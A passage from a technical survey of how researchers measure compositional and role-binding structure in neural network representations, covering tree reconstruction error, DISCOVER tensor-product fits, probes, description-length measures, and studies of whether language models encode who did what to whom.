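| man bites dog | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
| dog bites dog | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| man bites man | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |

If the composition rule is addition, the plain sum has an error of zero, even though its first two rows are identical. The matrix code has a higher error, even though it gives all four sentences different vectors. With (½, 0, ½, 0) for dog and (0, ½, 0, ½) for man, adding the word vectors misses each of the first two rows by a distance of 1 and matches the other two exactly, so the error is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. No other word vectors do better, because addition gives the first two sentences the same vector and their true vectors are 2 apart.

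If the rule is Ax + By, with matrices A and B that the computer also fits, both codes have an error of zero. The plain sum has no error because A and B can be equal. So we can't tell from either error alone whether a code is relational, but we can tell from the drop from one to the other, which is 0.5 for the matrix code and zero for the plain sum.

Andreas used addition for two-word phrases, where the question was whether a phrase means what its words suggest. Noun compounds with larger errors tended to get lower compositionality ratings from people, though the correlation was modest (−0.34). "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the lowest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" some of the highest. He used Ax + By for messages about pairs of objects, where it matters which colour goes with which shape.

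### How flexible should the composition rule be?

If the rule is too simple, structure shows up as error, as it did when the rule was addition and the representation was the matrix code. But a rule can also be flexible enough to fit any representation, even random vectors. If every input has its own tree, a lookup table that lists the right vector for every combination of parts always has zero error. Andreas concludes that the analyst has to restrict the rule in advance.

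*Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi, 2020) shows both problems on artificial codes that describe 25 colours and 25 shapes with short strings of symbols. In one code, a symbol means "blue" in first place and "square" in second. In another, each symbol depends on both the colour and the shape. Of seven measures, only TRE with the rule Ax + By gave good scores to all the codes with more complicated rules like these. With a small neural network in place of Ax + By, even random codes had a low error.

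Addition did about as well as Ax + By in these tests, probably because a colour never fills the shape's role. The vector for "blue" can specify both a symbol and its place in the message, so adding it to the vector for "square" loses no information. A test of relational structure needs fillers that can swap roles, such as a dog and a man, since either can bite the other.

Even a well-chosen rule can't exclude representations that are compositional only because they contain almost nothing. If a network gives every two-part input the same vector c, assigning c/2 to each part reproduces c exactly by addition. Andreas found that this happens in practice. He trained 100 pairs of networks, each with a speaker that described two objects in a short code and a listener that tried to reconstruct them. Codes with lower errors on the compositionality measure lost less accuracy on unfamiliar objects,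 but they also tended to earn lower rewards overall. In many of these low-error codes, the speaker sent the same message whatever it saw.

The size of the error is also hard to interpret, because some representations are easier to fit than others no matter which parts the analyst chooses. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) therefore divides the error by the error for randomly assigned parts, so a constant representation gets 0/0 instead of a perfect score. For relations, a more specific baseline would keep each sentence's words but randomly reassign who is the agent and who is the patient. After this shuffle, Ax + By would fit an order-blind code as well as before, but it would fit a relational code worse.

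Another way to limit flexibility is to take the parts' vectors from the model instead of fitting them. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, give the model a phrase and each of its two halves separately, and fit only the function that combines the halves' vectors. But a noun on its own has no role, so the fitted function has to supply the role and everything else that the sentence adds.

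### DISCOVER

A distance also treats all errors alike, although some affect the network much more than others. An error of 0.5 might be harmless, or it might be all that distinguishes the one who bites from the one who is bitten. In a 2026 paper, McCoy and colleagues address this with DISCOVER, a method that fits a tensor product to a network's vectors and then checks whether the network still works with the fitted vectors in their place.

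DISCOVER is easiest to apply to a network with two halves. An encoder turns the input into a vector E, and a decoder turns E into the output. The analyst chooses a role scheme, which is a rule for assigning a role to each item in the input. A computer then learns a vector f for each filler, a vector r for each role, a matrix W and an offset b, so that

W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

is as close as possible to E. This amounts to tree reconstruction with a tensor product as the composition rule. What differs is the score. The fitted vector replaces E, the decoder runs with no further training, and the score is the share of test inputs for which the whole output is correct. McCoy and colleagues call this the approximation accuracy.

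They tried five role schemes on networks that process lists of letters. The table shows the role each scheme gives to every letter in the list Q, M, Z, C.

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right to left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Two-sided | 0 before, 3 after | 1 before, 2 after | 2 before, 1 after | 3 before, 0 after |
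| Neighbours | start and M | Q and Z | M and C | Z and end |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

The null hypothesis is a bag of words, in which all letters share one role and the tensor product reduces to a plain sum of letter vectors. If a network's task depends on letter order, a bag shouldn't be able to replace the network's vectors. For six different letters in random order, a decoder that receives only a bag can get the order right at most once in 720 tries on average.

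### Results on letter sequences

The networks learned to copy, reverse or interleave a list of letters. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the two ends, so Q, M, Z, V, R becomes Q, R, M, V, Z. The lists had one to six letters, possibly with repeats. Each task had 50,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples.

McCoy and colleagues used four kinds of network. The multi-layer perceptron, which processes the whole input at once, and the GRU, which reads one letter at a time, both compress the list into a single vector. An ordinary transformer doesn't have to, because its decoder can use a separate vector for every letter, so they also built a "bottleneck" transformer whose decoder can use only the vector at the first position. They trained ten copies of each network on each task, and all 120 performed almost perfectly. They then fitted five role schemes to each one, for a total of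 600 fits.

The two-sided scheme worked in all twelve combinations of network and task. Its lowest average accuracy was 0.973, for bottleneck transformers that reverse lists, and the other eleven averages were above 0.99. The bag of words did poorly in all twelve, but it worked for networks that sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

Of the one-sided schemes, left-to-right roles tended to work better for copying, and right-to-left roles for reversing. For GRUs that reverse lists, right-to-left roles did nearly as well as two-sided ones, while left-to-right roles did badly. Neither one-sided scheme was good enough for most networks that interleave, which makes sense because interleaving depends on a letter's distance from both ends.

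How well a scheme fits seems to depend on whether its roles are suitable, not just on how many it has. For lists of up to six letters, the two-sided scheme has 21 roles, compared with six for each one-sided scheme. But the neighbours scheme has 729, one for each pair of possible neighbours, and it did worse than the two-sided scheme in every case. The one-sided schemes have the same number of roles as each other, yet their accuracies often differ widely.

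The comparison is less informative for the ordinary transformers. McCoy and colleagues assumed that each transformer vector contains one letter and its role, so those fits don't test whether several bound pairs can share a vector. The fits to the other three kinds of network do test this.

### What does a good fit leave open?

A successful fit doesn't show which roles the network uses, because a richer scheme can always reproduce a simpler one. Suppose a network uses left-to-right roles. The two-sided scheme can fit it equally well by giving the same vector to all roles with the same number of letters before, such as "1 before, 2 after" and "1 before, 3 after". Similarly, every scheme can reproduce a bag of words by giving all its roles the same vector.

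If the role vectors have enough entries and training finds the best fit, a two-sided scheme will therefore fit at least as well as a one-sided scheme, whatever the network does. This guarantee applies only to the distance measured on the sequences used for fitting. On new sequences, a richer scheme can do worse because it has more ways to fit chance patterns in the data. To find the roles a network uses, researchers would have to simplify a successful scheme until any further simplification lowered its accuracy. McCoy and colleagues didn't do this because they wanted to know whether the networks use some tensor product, not which one.

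The two-sided result shows that 21 roles are enough, but the evidence that the vectors are relational comes from the bag, which fails with only one role. Without the bag for comparison, high accuracy could simply mean that the task doesn't depend on order.

A good fit also doesn't prove that the pairs follow a shared rule. Showing that requires testing on pairs withheld from the fitting, as it does for Zhang and McCoy's codes. A later section covers this test. The decoder may also ignore much of E, so the fitted vectors can work perfectly while leaving out other information in the state.

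DISCOVER can also miss existing structure, because the analyst has to think of the right roles. In their 2018 study, McCoy and colleagues tested six role schemes on a network that combines digits according to a tree. Only the roles based on positions in that tree fitted it well. An analyst who had tried only positions in the list might have concluded that the network had no such structure. All six schemes failed for networks that read the digits in both directions. These networks may have used roles that nobody tried, or they may have had no reliable code to find, since they reproduced only 83% of the sequences correctly.

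The onion code, which marks a token's position by the size of the token's vector, should not cause a failure of this kind. It is a tensor product whose role vectors each have a single entry, such as 1, 0.1 and 0.01, so DISCOVER could fit it with left-to-right roles.

### Similarity tests and probes

A more direct test for relational structure is to swap the roles in a sentence and measure how much the state changes. The measure is usually cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A plain sum gives exactly 1. Plate's comparison of "John saw the fish" with "The fish saw John" was a test of this kind.

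Two role-reversed sentences can have very similar representations that still encode the roles. Suppose the representations share a component of length 10 and differ only in a component at right angles to it, which has length 1 and points in opposite directions for the two sentences. Their cosine similarity is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.98, but a later layer that reads only the small component could identify the agent every time.

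Low similarity doesn't prove that a state records roles either. Swapping the nouns also changes the word order, and the state may reflect only that. A passive sentence can help distinguish roles from word order. If the state records agents and patients, "The man was bitten by the dog" should be closer to "The dog bit the man" than to "The man bit the dog". If it mainly records word order, the passive may be closer to "The man bit the dog".

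Andreas also clarifies how similarity relates to compositionality. Under certain conditions on the distance, if a composition rule reproduces every vector to within ε, then

δ(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ Δ(d, d′) + 2ε

where Δ counts the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Compositional vectors thus can't be much further apart than their trees, but they can be much closer. If a network represents arithmetic expressions by their results, 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 have the same vector. This is a weakness of topographic similarity, a popular measure that checks whether distances between representations correlate with distances between the structures they stand for. A perfectly compositional code can get a low score.

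Probes avoid some of these problems because they test for a specific fact. If the test set includes every sentence both as written and with the agent and patient swapped, no probe can identify the agent more than 50% of the time from a state that is the same for both versions. A score well above 50% therefore shows that the state differs between them.

The next table compares how four codes would do on these tests, given long vectors, a large vocabulary and many sentences. The probe's test sentences are new combinations of familiar words.

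| Code | TRE with addition | TRE with Ax + By | Similarity after a role swap | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one vector for all sentences | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| plain sum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| matrix binding | above 0 | 0 | below 1 | up to 100% |
| a random vector for each sentence | high | high | near 0 | 50% |

The similarity test favours the random vectors, which are relational but useless for understanding a new sentence. The probe fails on them because nothing it learns from one sentence applies to another. A probe succeeds on new sentences only with matrix binding, so the probe is the best single test in this idealised comparison.

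Probes are less decisive in real networks. A linear probe can miss information that a more flexible one would find, but a flexible probe may compute much of the answer itself. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, point out that probe accuracy is often not clearly higher for trained networks than for networks with random weights, and that it can be similar for real linguistic labels and randomly assigned ones. A network with random weights may well give role-reversed sentences different states because its inputs differ, and a probe can learn to use that difference. A probe's success therefore doesn't show that training organised the information.

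A probe also doesn't account for the rest of the state. McCoy and colleagues contrast probes, which read one kind of information out of a vector, with DISCOVER, which tries to rebuild the whole vector. DISCOVER therefore gives better evidence about the form of a code, while a probe is better for checking a single fact without guessing that form.

### Measures based on description length

Voita and Titov propose counting how many bits it takes to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the network's states. The message is shorter when the information is easier to extract from those states. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two ways to estimate this length. One adds a penalty for the probe's complexity to a penalty for its errors. The other, prequential coding, trains the probe on the labels so far, has it predict the next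 one, and adds −log₂ p bits to the total, where p is the probability the probe gave the correct label.

For example, take 1,000 sentences in which a coin toss decides which noun is the agent. If the state contains no information about roles, encoding the labels takes about 1,000 bits. Suppose a probe on one state performs at chance for the first 100 sentences and then gives the correct answer a probability of 99%. The total is 100 + 900 × 0.0145, or about 113 bits. If a probe on another state performs at chance for the first 600 sentences before reaching 99%, the total is about 606 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the agent is much easier to read from the first state.

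Description length can also measure compositionality itself. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, define it as the ratio

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W)

where Z is a collection of a network's vectors and K is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. W is a set of "sentences" in an artificial language, chosen to make the overall description of Z as short as possible. K(Z|W) is the length of the program when the sentences are already available. It covers the rule that turns sentences into vectors and the corrections for any errors.

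This definition handles both trivial cases that cause trouble for tree reconstruction. A constant representation scores low because K(Z) is already small. Random vectors score low because the rule has to be a lookup table. With 100 words and three-word sentences, that table has a million entries, whereas a rule that gives each word a vector and joins the three needs only 100 entries. The analyst also doesn't have to supply the parts, because W comes from the compression.

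However, no algorithm can compute K exactly, and Elmoznino and colleagues didn't estimate C(Z) for any real network. They calculated it for artificial codes whose structure they knew. C(Z) behaved as they expected on these codes, while topographic similarity was highest for a vocabulary of one word, which can't express anything. For real data, they used a simpler version in which the sentences are given in advance, and estimated K(Z|W) with prequential coding. They applied this version to codes that pairs of networks had developed to describe objects. Codes from ordinary training scored 1, the lowest possible value, which means the link between messages and objects was arbitrary. Periodically resetting the networks and training them on the previous generation's messages raised the score.

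A newer definition starts from the object itself. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, object that most formal approaches depend on parts or combination rules that someone supplies. They split a string x into x_a and x_b, find the model that best compresses each piece and the whole, and define the new structure in the whole as

K(m_x | m_a, m_b)

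This is the length of the shortest program that produces the model of the whole from the models of the pieces. For instance, if two programs each contain the same block of code once, moving it into a shared function shortens the code only when the programs are joined. The definition measures whether combining pieces reveals a shared pattern. It does not measure which filler has which role, and the experiments use strings and images instead of a network's activations.

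None of these definitions gives roles much weight. Suppose a representation records two different nouns out of 100. Specifying the agent and the patient takes 13.3 bits, only one of which is for the roles. If the description lengths of the rule and the errors stay the same, losing the roles lowers C(Z) by less than 8%. A measure of relational content has to isolate that one bit. One could estimate the description length of the states twice, first given only the words and then given the words with their roles. For a plain sum, the two lengths would be equal.

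## Do model states tell role-reversed sentences apart?

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models have very similar states for "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer", and they had little success finding the roles in those states. In 2026, McCoy and colleagues trained decoders to reconstruct whole sentences from the state at the full stop, and for simple sentences these decoders never confused the subject with the object. Both results can be right because the studies tested different things. Together they suggest that the state at the full stop records who was mentioned where, but it is much less certain that it records who did what.

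### Why are reversed sentences closer than paraphrases?

Denning and colleagues tested BERT and GPT-2 Small, which have just over 100 million parameters each, and Llama 2 and Persimmon, which have 7 and 8 billion. They wrote 94 sentences and made four versions of each. For "The lawyer saved the author", the versions were:

| Change | Sentence | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| near-synonyms | The attorney rescued the writer. | same |
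| passive | The author was saved by the lawyer. | same |
| nouns swapped | The author saved the lawyer. | reversed |
| all three changes | The attorney was rescued by the writer. | reversed |

They then measured the cosine similarity between each version's state and the original's. They took the state at a special marker that opens the text for BERT, and at the full stop for the other models. In all four models, the sentence with swapped nouns was closer to the original than the passive was. This also held within most sentence sets, with estimates ranging from 77–91% of sets in Llama 2 to 95–100% in BERT.

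People's judgments showed the opposite pattern. When 117 participants rated pairs of sentences for similarity, they rated the passive about as close to the original as the version with synonyms, and the swapped sentence no closer than the version with all three changes.

A plain sum of word vectors would also put the swapped sentence closer to the original than the passive, because the passive adds "was" and "by" while the swap changes no words. But a state that records the roles perfectly could do the same. Suppose a state has three entries, one for the words (10 in every version), one for the construction (3 for active, −3 for passive) and one for the roles (1 if the lawyer is the agent, −1 if the author is).

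original: (10, 3, 1)

passive: (10, −3, 1)

nouns swapped: (10, 3, −1)

The original has a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the passive and 0.98 with the swapped sentence, yet a reader can always identify the agent from the third entry. The experiment is therefore good evidence that roles affect the overall state less than construction does, but weak evidence about whether later layers can read the roles.

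The comparison with people is also uneven, because people asked to rate similarity answer after working out what both sentences mean, whereas the model's state at a full stop is an intermediate step in predicting the next word.

### Can a linear classifier find the roles?

Since a small part of the state might hold the roles, Denning and colleagues looked for them with a classifier. They used 50 sets of sentences about giving, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". Each set had 12 constructions, each in two versions with opposite roles, for 1,200 sentences in total. The classifier received the difference between two sentences' states and predicted whether the sentences had the same roles. The researchers trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible test pairs.

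Most accuracies were below 60%, and guessing would score 50%. The best layer, in GPT-2 Small, averaged about 63%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions were held out. Accuracy shouldn't vary that much if the classifier had found a general code for agents. The classifier more likely learned a cue, such as which noun comes first, that matches the roles in some constructions but not in others.

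A linear classifier can also fail this task when the states do encode the roles. Suppose a state contains 1 if the man is the agent and −1 if the woman is. Subtracting one state from another gives 0 if the roles match, and either 2 or −2 if they don't, depending on which sentence comes first. A linear classifier has only one cut-off, so it can separate 0 from 2 or from −2, but not from both. If the two orders are equally common, it can't get more than 75% of the pairs right, even though each state shows the roles perfectly. The problem disappears if the sentence with the man as agent always comes first. The paper doesn't specify the order, and some of its accuracies are well above 75%, so this limit can't explain all the poor results. But it makes a low score weaker evidence that the roles are missing.

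The same study found clearer evidence of roles in BERT's attention. Denning and colleagues trained a classifier for each of BERT's 144 attention heads, using ten attention weights per sentence, all between the verb and the nouns. The classifier for the best head reached 79%, with little variation across constructions. In most constructions, the verb in this head attends more to the agent than to the patient, regardless of where the two nouns appear.

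Denning and colleagues contrast the heads with the hidden states, but a head computes its attention weights from those states. If the weights identify the agent, the activations at the verb and the nouns must together encode the roles. BERT therefore has the information, but it lies in the relation between several activations, so a linear test on one summary vector can easily miss it.

### How much can a decoder read from a full stop?

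McCoy and colleagues tested seven models: Gemma 3 27B, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS-20B, Pythia 12B, Qwen3 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took each model's activation vector for the full stop at five layers, from the first to the last, and trained a separate six-layer transformer to reconstruct the sentence from that vector alone.

The simplest sentences had the form "The spy helped the poet", with 80 nouns and 16 verbs in every combination. The decoders were right on every sentence left out of training, for all seven models and all five layers. If the states had held only a bag of words, the decoders could have scored at most 50% on a sentence and its reversal, so these states do distinguish role-reversed sentences.

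Longer inputs were harder. For lists of three to five nouns, the decoders typically reproduced the full list more than 85% of the time. A decoder given only an unordered set of five different nouns would get the order right once in 120 tries on average. For sentences with more varied grammar, including passives, relative clauses and pairs of clauses, accuracy was typically above 50%, which is fairly good given that a single wrong word counted as a failure.

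GPT-2 XL is from the same family as GPT-2 Small, and its states gave perfect results at every layer, so the age of the models isn't the main reason for the disagreement with Denning and colleagues. GPT-2 XL's larger size may have helped. Such simple sentences can be read without a six-layer decoder. Zhang and McCoy also trained linear probes on three language models' states at the full stops, and these probes identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy.

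The more important difference is in the tests. The decoders and probes were tested on the construction they were trained on, where the agent is always the second word, so a state that records only word order is enough to pass. Denning and colleagues' classifier had to recognise matching roles in constructions that were not in its training data, and word order alone is not enough for that.

McCoy and colleagues also replaced the real states with tensor product codes fitted by DISCOVER. When the codes had separate roles for subject, verb and object, the decoders still got every simple sentence right. As with other fits, this doesn't prove that the word–role pairs follow a shared rule, so the team repeated the fitting with some pairs left out. They did this for lists of five words and for sentences like "The spy helped the poet, and the judge called the baker", then tested the codes on examples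 containing the missing pairs.

If each pair had its own unrelated vector, the fitted code would contain no information about where the words in the missing pairs belong. A decoder could place the other words and then guess, but with n missing pairs it would be right at most 1/n! of the time, or 17% for three pairs. The codes for all seven models did substantially better than this limit. This is good evidence that the models build at least some of these pairs from a word and a role by a general rule, rather than representing every pair as a separate feature.

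### Word order or thematic role?

In "The spy helped the poet", the spy is the first noun, the subject and the agent, so success on such sentences doesn't show which of these the state records. The sentences with more varied grammar separate them better. McCoy and colleagues used these sentences to compare two role schemes. The two-sided scheme, which they had also used for lists of letters, defines a word's role by how many words come before and after it. A syntactic scheme defines it by the word's place in the grammar, such as "adjective describing the subject of the main verb".

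The two-sided scheme fitted much better. The decoders had to write out the sentence in its original order, which might have favoured codes for position. McCoy and colleagues therefore trained new decoders to produce a grammatical analysis instead, either as nested phrases or as links between words. The two-sided codes still worked best, and the researchers concluded that the state at the full stop mainly records the order of the words. They didn't fit a scheme whose roles were agent and patient, so the experiment doesn't test thematic roles directly.

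The perfect results at the first layer support the same conclusion. A single layer is unlikely to have analysed much grammar, but it can record word order. To do that, each head only has to weight the word positions differently from the other heads, as in the earlier example with two attention heads.

Some of Denning and colleagues' results also fit a code for word order. They grouped pairs of their sentences about giving by how many grammatical features differed, such as active or passive voice. In GPT-2 Small, pairs that differed in one feature were more similar if their roles matched, but pairs that differed in two or three were more similar if their roles were opposite. A pair that differs in all three features always has one active and one passive sentence. Changing to the passive usually reverses the order of the two people, so if the roles are also reversed, both sentences mention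 the people in the same order.

Word order may even explain part of the older evidence that model states record grammar. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) examined probes that read grammatical links from model states. The links they read best often joined words close together in a fixed order, as in "as well as". On a model trained on shuffled sentences, the probes did worse on every type of link. The link between a passive verb and its auxiliary, as in "was saved", went from one of the easiest to read to one of the hardest.

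*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of thematic roles. It tested Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models on 2,400 sentences about three pairs of people, such as a doctor and a nurse. Each person appeared as agent and as patient, named first in some sentences and second in others, across four types of construction. A linear probe trained and tested on the same pair of people read the roles from the final token with 98.9% accuracy for Qwen and about 98% for both Gemma models.

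This rules out the simplest code for word order, in which the state records separately whether the doctor came first and whether the verb was passive. The doctor is the agent when exactly one of these is true, that is, when she comes first in an active sentence or second in a passive one. A linear probe that adds the two facts can't exceed 75% accuracy. The probe did far better, so the state must combine word order with voice in some way.

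A two-sided position code already does this, because a passive sentence has more words. The table uses an example from the paper.

| Sentence | Doctor's role | Words before and after "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | agent | 1 and 3 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | agent | 6 and 0 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | patient | 1 and 5 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | patient | 4 and 0 |

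"Doctor" is in a different position in each sentence, so a probe could learn which positions go with which role even if nothing in the state marked agents. Such a probe might fail on "The doctor gently treated the lawyer", where "gently" moves "lawyer" to a later position. Testing the probe on constructions it wasn't trained on would help show whether it relies on position.

Dawlah and colleagues left out pairs of people instead. At the final token, a probe trained on two pairs and tested on the third was right only about 28% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Even a perfect binding code could fail this test, so the result doesn't rule out a general code for roles. With the matrix code Ax + By, swapping the doctor and the nurse changes the state by (A − B)(doctor − nurse). Swapping the driver and the passenger changes it by (A − B)(driver − passenger), which may point in a very different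 direction. The state doesn't mark which of the two people the researchers chose to ask about, so a probe trained on other pairs can't answer reliably. Dawlah and colleagues also attribute the failure to the set-up of the test.

The question "Is this word the agent?" makes sense for any noun when the probe is applied at the noun itself. The probes scored a modest 59–64% there on new pairs, but no probe at the noun can average more than 75% on active and passive sentences. These models read from left to right, so the state after "The doctor" is the same whether the next word is "treated" or "was".

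German allows a cleaner test. The five-word sentences "Der Hund beißt den Mann" and "Den Mann beißt der Hund" both mean that the dog bites the man. The articles mark the roles, so swapping "der" and "den" in either sentence makes the man the biter. If a state were only a sum of words bound to positions, a linear probe could identify the agent in at most three of these four sentences. *ROLECUE* (2026) uses sentences in German, Turkish, Japanese and other languages to test whether models that process both pictures and text mistake the first noun for the agent. Similar sentences could show whether a language model's state records thematic roles or only positions.

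### What can a trained decoder add?

A decoder can't recover a distinction that the state doesn't contain, so the perfect results on simple sentences can't be due to the decoder's power. But if the state records the words and their order, a six-layer transformer decoder can learn enough grammar to work out who did what, as a person can from the written sentence. A correct grammatical analysis from such a decoder therefore doesn't show that the language model had already made it.

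A decoder can also have trouble reading information that is there. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoders reproduced 71% of the sentences with varied grammar from the real states, but 96% from the fitted two-sided codes, though they weren't trained on those codes. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the real states follow the same code imperfectly, while the fitted codes follow it exactly. That is plausible, and the higher score is evidence that the decoders rely on this code. But the fitted codes are built from the correct words and positions, so the 96% doesn't measure how much information the real states contain. Some of the apparent noise in the real states may also be information that GPT-OSS uses for other purposes, such as predicting the next sentence.

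Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, measured how much a readout's own training can contribute. They trained four small transformers on Wikipedia text, then gave them questions such as "Who took a walk?" together with a sentence containing the answer. A linear readout had to mark the answer. They scored the overlap between its answer and the correct words using F1, out of 100.

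| What the researchers trained | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| readout and word vectors, on top of random layers | 24.2 | 26.1 |
| readout and word vectors, on top of layers trained on Wikipedia | 36.4 | 44.7 |
| the whole model, after training on Wikipedia | 44.6 | 65.8 |

In the largest model, the readout scored 26 points with layers that had learned nothing about language (first row). Learning to predict text therefore accounts for only about 19 of the 45 points in the second row. Training the whole model on the questions added another 21. These sentences also came from ordinary text, where common sense is often enough to find the answer. In "The dog took a long walk in the park", only the dog could have taken the walk.

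The same comparison would be useful for the full-stop experiments, since a strong decoder might recover a lot from an untrained model too. The perfect results after a single layer are a reason to check this.

### Do roles appear when a question needs them?

A model could keep the words and their order and identify the agent only when a later question requires it, rather than working out the thematic roles by the end of the sentence. Dawlah and colleagues followed their sentences with "Who treated someone?" or a similar question. Qwen3.6-27B preferred the right person 79% of the time, Gemma 3 12B 88% and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B 99%. The sentences included passives, and the agent came first in some and second in others, so always choosing the first noun would have scored about 50%. The models can therefore identify thematic roles, whether or not their states already encode them at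 the end of the sentence.

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families several facts and then a question about one of them, and examined the state after the question. After "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", a question about Carol produced a state typical of questions about the second fact in 96–99% of cases, although Carol is the third person mentioned. The models tracked the order of the facts, not just the order of the names.

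For facts like "Alice loves Bob", the state also depended on which participant the question asked for. Knowing only the fact's place in the list and the participant's place in the fact, Zhou could predict between 65% and 82% of the variation between questions. So by the time a model answers, its state separates the one who loves from the one who is loved. But in an active sentence like this one, the one who loves is also the subject and comes first, so we can't tell from this result whether the model uses role, grammatical subject or word order.

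## Do models act on bound structure?

To test whether a model uses the roles that probes and decoders can read, researchers can change a filler–role pair in the model's activations and check whether its answer changes to match.

An edit can shift a model's answer without changing who did what, so a shifted answer is not enough to show that the model acts on bound structure. Dawlah and colleagues estimated a direction for each person in their sentences, for example by subtracting the average state with the doctor as patient from the average state with the doctor as agent. In two of three models, pushing activations along such directions shifted the answers to questions like "Who treated someone?" But a push could do this by making "the doctor" a more likely answer regardless of the doctor's role. A change in binding should affect sentences with the doctor as agent differently from sentences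 with the doctor as patient, and on that measure the pushes did no better than control pushes of the same size.

### Replacing one pair

McCoy and colleagues made more specific edits. In a tensor product code, a sentence's vector is a sum with one term for each filler–role pair, so replacing a pair takes one subtraction and one addition. Take the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists." To make the economists polite instead of the tourists, the edit turns a state h into

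h − v(polite, object adjective) + v(polite, subject adjective)

Here h is the state the model actually computed, and each v is a vector calculated from the fitted code for one filler-role pair. The rest of h stays the same, including anything the code failed to capture. If the model relies on these pairs, it should continue as though its input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists." Zhang and McCoy's calculated patches used the same arithmetic but only replaced one filler with another.

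Editing fillers also worked well on the letter networks and on states at full stops. But a separately trained decoder read the edited full-stop states, so those results don't show that the language model itself uses the pairs. McCoy and colleagues therefore had GPT-OSS-20b do six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions.

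The first experiment replaced GPT-OSS's states with states calculated from a fitted code, at every layer and for every token that varied between examples. Average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task. In the code that worked best, each token's state contains that token and all earlier ones, with roles suited to the task, such as "subject noun" or "second letter in the list x".

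Replacing "spy" with "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet." therefore means editing the states at "spy" and at every later token, in all 25 layers. The role differs at each token because it combines the spy's position with the position of the token being edited. At "helped", for example, the role is roughly "subject noun, as recorded at the verb".

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and GPT-OSS gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. The table shows some of the results.

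| Task | Edit | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | change a number, such as 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Arithmetic | swap two numbers | 97.8% |
| Python | change which function the program calls | 95% |
| Python | move a letter from one list to another | 95% |
| Present tense | move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Present tense | move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
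| Present tense | move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

Most of these are above the average, so some of the other kinds must have done noticeably worse. But the successes are hard to explain as a simple bias toward certain words. Changing 3 to 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and GPT-OSS has to calculate the new answer from the edited states. Moving a relative clause can require a verb in the answer to change from singular to plural, and GPT-OSS usually made that change too.

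### Where does the model keep a role?

McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the states at the word they wanted to change. For most changes of filler, this worked almost as well as editing all the later tokens, but it succeeded much less often for changes of role. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mainly at that word, where later layers can retrieve it, while information about the word's place in the structure extends across the tokens that follow.

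A word's own state may encode its role even though the role edits failed. After a single-token edit, the state at "polite" links the adjective to the economists, but the states at later tokens still link it to the tourists. The failures show only that the word's own state doesn't usually determine which role the model acts on. Inspecting one token at a time can therefore mislead, because the token with the clearest "polite" feature may be the wrong place to look for who is polite.

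GPT-OSS doesn't add position vectors to its activations. Position affects only the comparison of queries and keys in attention, so a role edit can't work by rewriting a built-in position label. But it could still change word order that GPT-OSS has recorded for itself, without changing anything grammatical. To test this, McCoy and colleagues compared edits such as these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
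- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

Both edits move "popular" from fifth to eighth place, but between different grammatical positions. If only a word's numerical place mattered, the vectors for the two edits would be interchangeable. Each edit worked 94–100% of the time on its own kind of sentence. Swapping the edits reduced success to 0–7% for sentences with prepositional phrases, like these, and to 0–61% for sentences with relative clauses.

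Word counts therefore can't explain the edits, but neighbouring words might explain some of the difference. The first edit moves "popular" from after "behind the" to after "recognizes the", and the second does the opposite. Exchanged edits worked most often in the sentences with relative clauses, where both edits move the adjective to or from the same place, after "advises the".

This evidence for grammar contrasts with the states at full stops, which mainly recorded word order. The difference in tasks may explain this, since putting a sentence into the passive requires identifying its subject and object. The main clauses given to GPT-OSS were all active, so the subject was also the agent. The edits therefore show that GPT-OSS uses grammatical positions, but not whether it has a separate code for agents and patients.

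### Does a rule build the pairs?

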